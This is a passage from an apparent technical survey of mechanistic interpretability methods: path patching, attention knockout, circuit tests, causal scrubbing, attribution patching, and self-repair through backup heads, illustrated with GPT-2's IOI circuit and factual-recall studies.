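More flexible methods have since beaten DAS on some variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB in which one team added nonlinear functions to DAS during training. For a city's country in Llama-3.1 8B, average accuracy rose from 58% to 70%. For the carried 1 it did not improve (53%, compared with 54%), and Mueller and colleagues had already suggested that the model may have no such variable. Higher accuracy does not necessarily mean better localization, because a sufficiently flexible method can learn a variable that the model does not use. Arad and colleagues therefore call for further controls before anyone treats these gains as discoveries about the model.

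## Cutting connections: path patching and attention knockout

An ordinary patch changes its target component and can also change everything later in the network. Patching one head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, for example, can alter the 72 heads in layers 6 to 11. If the logit for "Mary" then falls, the head may have been raising that logit directly, or it may only have been influencing where a later head attends. Path patching separates these cases by sending the new value along a chosen path while other paths keep their original values.

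### One sender and its receivers

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find the IOI circuit. The experimenter picks a sender, which is one attention head, and one or more receivers, such as the queries of some later heads or the final residual stream. The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run it on a new prompt and save the sender's output.
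3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the new prompt. Freeze all other heads at their outputs from run 1, but let the MLPs recompute. Record the values that the receivers would now take.
4. Run the original prompt once more, insert the recorded values at the receivers, and let everything after them compute normally.

The route's effect is the change in logit difference between the first run and the last. Freezing the other heads in run 3 blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. Run 4 freezes nothing, so the result includes the receivers' downstream effects.

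A "direct" route in this sense can still pass through MLPs. Miller and colleagues explain that Wang and colleagues expected IOI to depend on attention alone, because the task only requires moving information between tokens.

### A three-component example

Suppose that components A, B and C each add a number to the output. B reads A and C reads B:

$$b = 2a \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}b \qquad\qquad \text{output} = a + b + c$$

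On the clean prompt, $a = 2$, so the output is 2 + 4 − 2 = 4. On the corrupted prompt, $a = 0$ and the output is 0. The table shows what happens when A's corrupted value travels along different routes in a clean run.

| Route | A adds | B adds | C adds | Output | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All routes (ordinary patch) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A → output | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| A → B, then everything after B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
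| A → B → output | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| A → B → C → output | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | −2 |

The ordinary patch gives the total effect, 4. Path patching shows that 2 of this is direct and B mediates the other 2. The mediated part combines two effects, because B adds 4 to the output but also causes C to subtract 2. The four-run procedure can't separate them when A is the sender and B the receiver, because it recomputes everything after B.

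### Patching any set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalized the method to any set of paths from input to output. They do this by giving each path its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running total. Written out in full, it computes

$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

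where $x_0$ to $x_3$ are normally all the same input. To test the claim that $f_1$ ignores the output of $f_0$, the experimenter changes only $x_3$ to a different input. If the claim is right, the output stays the same.

The two versions also ask different questions. Wang and colleagues corrupt one route and look for damage. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues corrupt every path that a hypothesis calls unimportant and check that the damage is small. Their score is

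$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change when unimportant paths get the other input}}{\text{average change when all paths get it}}$$

The number of paths grows quickly with depth. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP stages, and a signal can pass through or skip each one, which gives $2^{24}$ (about 17 million) routes even without counting separate heads or positions, so in practice hypotheses have to describe groups of paths.

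Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the score to the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. In this account, a previous token head supplies the induction head's keys, while its queries and values come straight from the token embeddings. On ordinary web text, these paths explained only 28.2% of what the model's two induction heads contributed to its predictions. Three additions raised the score:

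- Letting other first-layer heads pass on information about the relevant tokens raised it to 48.6%.
- Letting the heads match up to three consecutive tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%.
- Allowing for a second behavior in one of the heads raised it to 73.5%. This head also promotes words that tend to recur, such as names, whether or not the preceding word matches.

The standard account therefore describes a real part of what these heads do but leaves out most of it. Even a perfect score would show only that the chosen paths are sufficient. If a behavior depends on a majority vote among identical components, any majority of them would score 100%.

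### How path patching found the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues started from the logits and worked backward. At each stage, they tested every head as a sender, then used the heads they had found as the next receivers. The new prompts used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names.

| Receiver | Heads with notable effects | Where those heads attend | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream, last token | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | The names, mainly "Mary" | Name movers |
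| Final residual stream, last token | 10.7, 11.10 (opposite effect) | The names | Negative name movers |
| Queries of the name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The second "John" | S-inhibition |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 0.1, 3.0 | The first "John" | Duplicate token |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 5.5, 6.9 | The token after the first "John" | Induction |
| Keys of the induction heads | 2.2, 4.11 | The previous token | Previous token |

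Wang and colleagues used judgment in choosing which paths to trace. They traced the name movers' queries but skipped the values, which seemed only to copy names, and the keys, because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its position to hold much information about the task. A search through the S-inhibition heads' keys added three more heads with less distinct attention patterns.

Path patching shows that a head affects a receiver but not what the head does, so Wang and colleagues tested function separately. To check that name mover heads copy names, they passed the representations of single names through each head's weights. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

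They also looked for where the S-inhibition heads get the position signal they send. They replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences where the names' positions were altered. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads in the same way. Changing the repeated name but not its position reduced it by less than 8% as much. These earlier heads therefore seem to supply the position of the repeated name but not its identity.

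The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With similar sentences about "John", the rate was 0.4%, so extra text alone did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

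The largest gap is the MLPs. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of these together left the model unable to do the task. The search also missed the backup name movers until Wang and colleagues removed the main ones.

### Attention knockout

Attention knockout cuts a connection between two token positions and needs no second prompt. A head turns its matching scores $s$ into attention weights with a softmax, so the weight that position $r$ gives to position $c$ is

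$$A_{rc} = \frac{e^{s_{rc}}}{\sum_{k \leq r} e^{s_{rk}}}$$

Setting $s_{rc}$ to $-\infty$ makes the numerator zero. If the experimenter does this for every head in a layer, no information can pass directly from $c$ to $r$ in that layer.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, 2023) used attention knockout to study when facts reach the end of a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by". They tested GPT-2 XL on 1,209 prompts that it completed correctly and the 28-layer GPT-J on 1,199. They blocked attention from the last token in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

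Blocking the last token's attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about what kind of answer to give thus seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does. Most of the subject information comes from the last subject token. In GPT-2 XL, blocking all the other subject tokens usually left the prediction intact, while blocking that one typically cut the probability by 50–100%.

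These results fit the early and late sites that Meng and colleagues found with causal tracing, and they also show when information moves between tokens and by what route. Geva and colleagues then examined what information the last token collects. In 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, the attention output of at least one layer had the final answer as its top token. When they blocked attention to the subject, this fell to 30.2%. They conclude that attention heads usually select the right attribute from a subject representation that already contains many attributes.

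To see what builds that representation, they removed whole stages instead of single connections. They decoded the representation at the last subject token into its 50 most likely words and measured what share were related to the subject. Setting ten consecutive early MLP outputs to zero reduced this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. In 2025, Choe and colleagues used a similar knockout and found an exception in Qwen-based models, where early attention matters more.

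### What a knockout can miss or exaggerate

Attention weights add up to 1, so blocking one position increases the weight on the others. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 to three positions. If the experimenter blocks the first, the other two rise to 0.60 and 0.40. The head now writes ten times as much from each of them, and this increase could do more damage than losing the information from the first position.

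Geva and colleagues found a sign of such a problem when blocking the first position in the prompt substantially lowered the answer's probability, whichever token was there. When they repeated the experiment without blocking that position, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The peaks stayed in the same order, so the results support the timing of the effects better than their sizes.

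A knockout can also miss information that arrives another way. In "Beats Music is owned by", information about the subject can pass to the token "owned" and from there to the last token. Information may also have reached the last token in layers before the blocked ones. Blocking a wider window of layers reduces this second leak but locates the transfer less precisely. With a one-layer window, blocking attention to the relation in GPT-2 XL had no noticeable effect, perhaps because several layers transfer the same information.

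### Testing a whole circuit

To test their finished circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences that use the same template but three unrelated names. These averages preserve information about grammar but remove the information that one name is repeated.

Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference and $F(C)$ its value when only circuit $C$ is intact. $C \setminus K$ means the circuit without the components in $K$. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

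- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs like the full model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** the two still match after the same damage, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit.
- **Minimality:** every component $v$ in the circuit matters in some condition, so there is a set $K$ of other components for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

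If a model has two identical subcircuits, either of which can do the task alone, a circuit containing only one of them is faithful but not complete, because removing that subcircuit leaves the circuit empty while the model still works. A circuit containing both is complete. It is also minimal, even though removing one component from it does no harm, because that component becomes essential once the other subcircuit is removed.

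The IOI circuit's score of 87% is a faithfulness gap of 0.46, out of a full logit difference of 3.56. The circuit passed the completeness test when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gaps, they found gaps of up to 3.09. Every head passed their minimality test, though some changed the result by little more than 1%.

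A simpler circuit, without the backup or negative heads, had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. But removing random sets or classes of heads showed that it was much less complete.

### How the score depends on the test

Miller and colleagues re-tested the IOI circuit while varying seemingly minor details. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit in terms of connections but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced connections instead, the score rose well above the original 87%. The median was far over 100% when they used averages as replacement values and the token positions that the circuit specifies. Presumably, the extra connections that this test cuts normally lower the logit difference.

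Other choices had smaller but consistent effects. Scores were lower when the replacement values came from individual prompts instead of averages, and when the test ignored the specified token positions. They were higher on sentences where the repeated name came first, and rose with the number of sentences averaged.

The effect was more extreme for a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues used replacement values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, the circuit never gave the right answer. This was worse than guessing, which would be right a third of the time, because the replacement values supported a wrong sport. The original study aimed to locate where recall happens, not to isolate everything the task needs, so the score does not refute it.

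No single score is correct, because the replacement values help define the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters. Setting it to zero breaks the program, so a circuit based on zero ablation must include it. Replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input. Three automatic search methods seemed to make mistakes on this model, but all three found the right circuit once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to run the methods and to define the correct circuit.

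For IOI, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if the question is only how the model selects between names. They also recommend testing a circuit at the level it was defined, whether components or connections.

### Causal scrubbing

The methods so far test whether parts of a network matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) also tests claims about what those parts represent. Suppose a network receives three numbers, and a researcher claims that one part of it checks only whether the first number is greater than 3. If the claim is right, replacing that part's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4) should not change the result, since the first number exceeds 3 in both. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can take their activations from any input.

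The algorithm starts at the output and works back toward the input, making every replacement that the hypothesis allows. One run may therefore combine values from dozens of inputs. The score is the share of the model's performance that remains after the replacements.

Redwood Research tested an explanation of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The explanation preserved 84–88% of performance when the claims about some heads were spelled out, but only 72% when all of them were. For induction heads, on text where induction often helps, the standard account preserved 35% and a more elaborate version preserved 86%.

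A high score can still be misleading. The method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It may also overrate a hypothesis that omits components that work against the right answer, such as negative name movers, since removing them improves performance.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later called the score the most reasonable available measure of how much an explanation covers. But he wrote that he did not really know what the numbers meant, and that the low scores were part of why the team stopped working on interpretability. He now prefers to judge such work by whether it helps with practical tasks. A reply to his review reports that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic held up well. Geiger (2025) treats path patching and causal scrubbing as special cases of causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions.

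### Estimating every connection from gradients

Testing every connection exactly takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 28,512 connections between heads in different layers, counting queries, keys and values separately. ACDC tests connections one at a time and needs a separate run for each, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes. Even single components can be too numerous to test individually. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

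Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated effect of noising on the metric $L$ is

$$\left(z_u^{\text{corrupted}} - z_u^{\text{clean}}\right)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{\text{in}}}$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ and $v_{\text{in}}$ is the input to $v$. After two forward passes and one backward pass, each additional connection costs only a multiplication of two vectors. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced this version, called edge attribution patching. It keeps the connections with the largest estimates, positive or negative.

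The estimates can be poor. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice as large. The method still matched the published circuits, which are an imperfect reference, better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. The estimates were good enough for a search, which only has to rank the important connections near the top.

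Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which the method misses important components:

- **Saturated attention:** If a head gives almost all its attention to one token, a small change in the matching score barely affects the weight, so the gradient is close to zero. Suppose the weight is $1/(1 + e^{-s})$ and $s$ falls from 7 to −3. The gradient at 7 predicts a fall in weight of 0.009, but the true fall is 0.95.
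- **Cancellation:** Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient exaggerates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is only 0.025.

To correct for saturation, they recalculate the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the model. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. For cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer. On Pythia-12B, these changes greatly reduced the number of important components that the estimates ranked too low.

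Another variant uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs:

$$\left(z_u^{\text{corrupted}} - z_u^{\text{clean}}\right)^\top \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{\text{in}}} \bigg|_{x_{\text{corrupted}} + \frac{k}{m}(x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{corrupted}})}$$

With $m = 1$, this is ordinary attribution patching. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$, which takes five times as long. Averaging helps when the gradient at the clean input is unrepresentative, but the intermediate inputs are blends of two prompts that the model would not normally receive. In their tests with up to 50 steps, all values of $m$ above 2 gave similarly faithful circuits, even though the scores did not accurately approximate the effects of real patches.

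Attribution patching produced the circuits of connections that scored so well on IOI in the MIB benchmark, but its estimate for any one connection in them may be far off. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to decide which components to patch first, then measuring the top candidates with real patches. To look for components the estimates missed, they patch random groups of the remaining components, which puts a statistical limit on how large any overlooked effect could be.

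## Self-repair and backup components

The backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found can compensate for most of the damage from removing the main ones. On the IOI prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 2.57, and removing all three name movers lowers it by only 0.28, which makes them look unimportant. But removing them together with eight backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

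The backups together added 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model and 1.68 after the researchers removed the name movers, a rise of 1.11. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when they removed the name movers alone. That is about half the drop that the rise of 1.11 would suggest, perhaps because other components compensated in turn.

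### Measuring self-repair

Self-repair is the gap between what a removed component was contributing directly and what the output loses. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it for a single attention head. The head's direct contribution to a logit is what its own output adds, with the final normalization held fixed. Then

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

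Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and replacing its output with one from unrelated text reduces that contribution to zero. If the logit then falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The name "self-repair" can mislead, because the formula can give a gap even when nothing takes over the head's job. In one of Rushing and Nanda's examples, an early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later one reads that signal and subtracts $0.7x$. Deleting the early component removes both terms, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ and the formula gives a self-repair of $0.7x$. Much of the later dispute is about how often this happens and how often a backup component actually takes over the head's job.

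### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. At the last token, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with values from 15 other prompts. They compared every layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit before and after each replacement.

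For most layers and prompts, deleting a layer's output lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution to it. One would expect the drop to be at least as large as that contribution, since later layers may also depend on the deleted output. Later layers compensated in two ways. In one example, deleting the attention output of layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers barely changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. In addition, several late MLP layers that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less after the deletion.

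In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The study that named the Hydra effect found its tightest relationship at layer 23, where a linear fit on the contribution removed from each prompt explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Nearly all the compensation at that layer came from MLPs pushing the logit down less, and hardly any came from other attention heads taking over.

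According to McGrath and colleagues, the researchers who discovered backup heads suspected that dropout caused them, since it might reward redundancy. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components by itself.

### Normalization and neurons that stop opposing

Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair in single heads on ordinary text, rather than in whole layers on factual prompts. They ablated heads in several model families, using up to a million tokens per model, and examined the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct contribution was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount for any one head varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the correct logit rose after the head was ablated.

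Part of the repair came from the final normalization step (LayerNorm in many models), which divides the residual stream by a scale factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scale factors before and after the ablation,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

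Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Normalization has made up 0.29 of the missing 0.5 without any later head or neuron responding.

Across many layers, this effect restored about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to avoid extreme values. The effect also varies with the type of ablation. For one Pythia-160M head, the scale factor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

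The metric matters even more, because rescaling multiplies whatever the experimenter measures, and a logit difference is usually much smaller than a logit. If the experimenter measures a logit difference of 3 instead of the logit of 15, the same rescaling restores only 0.05 of the 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to individual MLP neurons. Most of the top repairing neurons lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, an effect they call anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the top neuron in the final MLP layer compensated for at least 10% of one ablated head's contribution on more than 40% of the selected tokens. But the top repairing neurons differ from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in both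 directions, so adding up only the top ones can overstate their share of the repair.

The negative name mover heads in the IOI circuit also compensate for ablation. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower the logit difference by less. McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference rose. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total increase. The backup heads compensate differently, since they have no large negative effect to reduce.

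Rushing and Nanda speculate that such backups arise from what they call iterative inference. In this account, several heads can do the same job, and once the first one does it, its output keeps later heads from repeating it. They found support for this when they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the main name movers normally receive, and the backups began to move names. One piece of evidence against the explanation is that induction heads and previous token heads do not seem to have backups.

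### Finding a backup that looks irrelevant

*Conditional Co-Ablation* starts from the problem that a perfect backup may leave no trace in the intact model. Let $q$ be 1 when the main components are present and 0 when they are gone, and let $a$ be the backup's activation, normally 1. The signal that reaches the output is

$$q + (1 - q)\,a$$

While $q$ is 1, the output is 1 regardless of $a$. Deleting the backup therefore has no effect and its gradient is zero, as for a component not connected to the output. When $q$ is 0, however, the backup supplies the entire signal. A score based only on a component's own activation, gradient and deletion effect in the intact model cannot distinguish this backup from an unconnected component.

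The method therefore deletes each candidate twice, once from the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of main components. Let $v$ be the change in the logits that a deletion causes, $p_i$ the intact model's probability for token $i$, and $\bar{v}$ the average of $v$ weighted by these probabilities. The size of the effect, averaged over prompts, is

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar{v})^2\right]$$

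and the candidate's score is the growth in this size:

$$\text{score} = \mathcal{E}(v_{\text{main set removed}}) - \mathcal{E}(v_{\text{intact}})$$

The subtraction lowers the scores of components that already had an effect before the removal. Before squaring, the change in the candidate's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed set. The score does not require a label for the right answer, and calculating it for all heads in GPT-2 small took about six seconds.

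The researchers tested the method on the 141 heads that are not main name movers, eight of which are known backups. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Ranking of the heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
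| Growth in effect | 0.941 |
| Growth in effect, with normalization frozen | 0.983 |
| Growth in effect after removing other heads instead | 0.40 |

The last row is the most informative control. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers chose the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall change in the output. Removing these sets did not trigger the backup heads, so the response is specific to losing the name movers rather than a general reaction to damage. The second-to-last row rules out normalization as the source of the signal.

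Still, 0.941 somewhat overstates how well the method works. There are only eight backups to find, so a few false alarms near the top of the ranking matter a lot. Average precision, which penalizes them, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the intact-model score. The labels also come from earlier experiments that removed the name movers and watched what changed, so the test is partly a comparison of one removal experiment with another.

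The role of the selected heads is less clear. Removing the name movers while holding the top eight heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. Adding these eight to a circuit without backups also brought its response to losing the name movers closer to the full model's, reducing the mismatch from 0.47 to 0.24. But deleting the eight along with the name movers gave a logit difference 0.99 away from the result of deleting the known backups, not much closer than the 1.24 for random heads.

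Beyond IOI's name movers, the evidence for the score is positive but weak. In 12 tests covering four kinds of head, the rank correlation between the score and the harm caused by preventing each head's response was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12. In each of eight other models, adding the top-scoring heads to an induction circuit worked better than adding random heads. In five of those models, it also worked better than adding the next-strongest induction heads.

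### Repair as opposition already present

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to repair a signal after an ablation were already opposing it. In their view, the ablation merely releases these components, and none steps in to compensate.

Deleting a signal tests a component's response at only one point, so it cannot show whether the component switches on when the signal disappears or always responds in proportion to it. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried more than half of the effect on the verdict.

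Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on the presented statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner statement, and $m$ the midpoint of the two. Setting the neuron to any value $v$ then amounts to a dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the true and false statements, and −1 is an ordinary patch from the partner statement. Standard ablations also apply a dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose its size. Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Replacing it with the mean, 4, gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which overshoots a full patch, and 2 on the false statement, which strengthens the original signal.

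The next step is to measure how much a later component contributes at each dose. With the core dosed, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the component's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how far the verdict's margin fell. They propose that this contribution follows a straight line:

$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is what the component contributes regardless of the core, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the core's signal changes the component's contribution. A component with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, and one with a positive $\gamma$ is a relay. One Gemma neuron has an own value of −0.33 on true statements and a $\gamma$ of −0.73. It contributes −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at dose 0 and 0.40 at dose −1. At dose −1 the core's signal favors the wrong verdict, so the neuron supports the right one by opposing the core.

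Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, whose output weights favor or suppress words about truth. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of them, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variance depending on the model. The weights partly indicated the strength of the coupling, since slopes tended to be larger where what the core writes aligned more closely with what the later direction reads (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82).

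They then intervened at varying strengths on two of the three IOI name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, and measured the responses of the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven heads responded reliably and roughly linearly, and all seven acted against the change. Five of these are backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Negative name mover 10.7 had a much steeper slope of −0.89. The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response that became straighter when the researchers intervened on 10.7 along with 9.6 and 9.9.

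The count of 68 is weaker evidence of linearity than it seems, because it comes from a test of whether the slope is zero. The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, so almost any smooth curve would predict the responses there, and a quadratic fitted them about six times better than the line did. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the line no longer fits. The IOI result is also somewhat fragile. Without the data from the intact model, two of the later heads no longer pass, and a head that the dosed name movers cannot influence now passes.

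A more basic problem is that a linear relationship does not distinguish the two accounts. In the formula for a perfect backup above, the backup's contribution is $(1-q)\,a$, which rises linearly as the main signal $q$ fades. A test based on linearity would classify it as a counterweight, even though it opposes nothing in the intact model. The sign of the contribution before any intervention is a better test. The Gemma neuron's contribution was clearly negative, so release describes it well. The eight IOI backups together contributed 0.57 in the right direction before the intervention and nearly tripled this afterward, which is more than the loss of a negative contribution. One can still say that the name movers were suppressing them all along, but this describes the same behavior as saying that the backups take over when the name movers are removed.

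### Do backups respond or stop opposing?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate the two kinds of repair by bookkeeping. They removed heads that retrieve the answer on the IOI task, as name movers do, in six Pythia models trained on the same data. The output then loses

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $D$ is the direct contribution removed and $R$ is suppression released by heads like the negative name movers. $B$ is the change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of normalization. The table shows the results for damage of about 0.8 logits, with $B$ split into heads and MLPs. A negative loss means that the model did slightly better than before.

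| Model | Removed ($D$) | Suppression released ($R$) | Other heads | MLPs | Normalization ($N$) | Output lost ($H$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
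| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smallest models repaired all the damage. The 410M model relied mainly on released suppression, while the next two showed no released suppression and relied on other heads. This difference is hard to reconcile with a single mechanism, though the "other heads" column could include heads that opposed the answer without qualifying as suppression heads.

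The columns are not independent either. In the 1B model, a single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response among the other heads. Holding it at its original output should have caused a loss of about one logit, but the loss was only 0.10. Also holding the suppression heads at their original outputs raised the loss to 0.82, slightly more than the original damage. Presumably there was no suppression to reduce while the backup head was restoring the answer, so the suppression heads responded only when it could not. One route can therefore replace the other, so a component's share of the repair does not measure how much the model would lose without it.

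To find out what the suppression and backup heads respond to, Gupta and colleagues cut the direct paths from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, while every other component received the retrieval heads' output as usual. The suppression heads still suppressed less, so they respond directly to the retrieved signal. On average, the backup heads contributed more after a full ablation, but about the same or slightly less after the cut.

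The cut should have produced the backup response if the backups simply counteracted the name movers' output after reading it directly, or if they directly detected a signal that the task was already done. Gupta and colleagues conclude that backups respond to changes in the wider computation. The dose account can accommodate this because its slopes include indirect routes, but its comparison of weights considers only direct ones. The experiments also used different models and removed different heads, so nobody has yet run the path cut and the dose series on the same backups.

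The table also shows that repair weakens with scale. The 410M model's suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the intact model, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model, so the larger model has less suppression to release. The larger models still respond. The 12B model lost another 0.30 logits when the responding heads were held at their original outputs, but this response was spread over 34 heads, and changes elsewhere may have cancelled much of it.

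Gupta and colleagues were mainly interested in compression, which damages components without deleting them. When they reduced the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits, 55% of the loss in the heads' contribution reached the output in the 410M model and 91% in the 12B model. In OPT, another model family, the share rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. When they removed half of all heads at random, repair did not steadily increase or decrease with model size.

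### How to read a small ablation effect

The accounts make different predictions, and the useful measurements come from before the ablation as well as after it.

| Source of repair | Contribution in the intact model | Change after the ablation | Limit on the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | Zero or positive | Grows | How well the backup can do the job |
| Counterweight | Negative | Shrinks toward zero | The opposition it had, unless the ablation reverses the signal |
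| Normalization | None of its own | Enlarges all remaining contributions | How much the residual stream shrinks |

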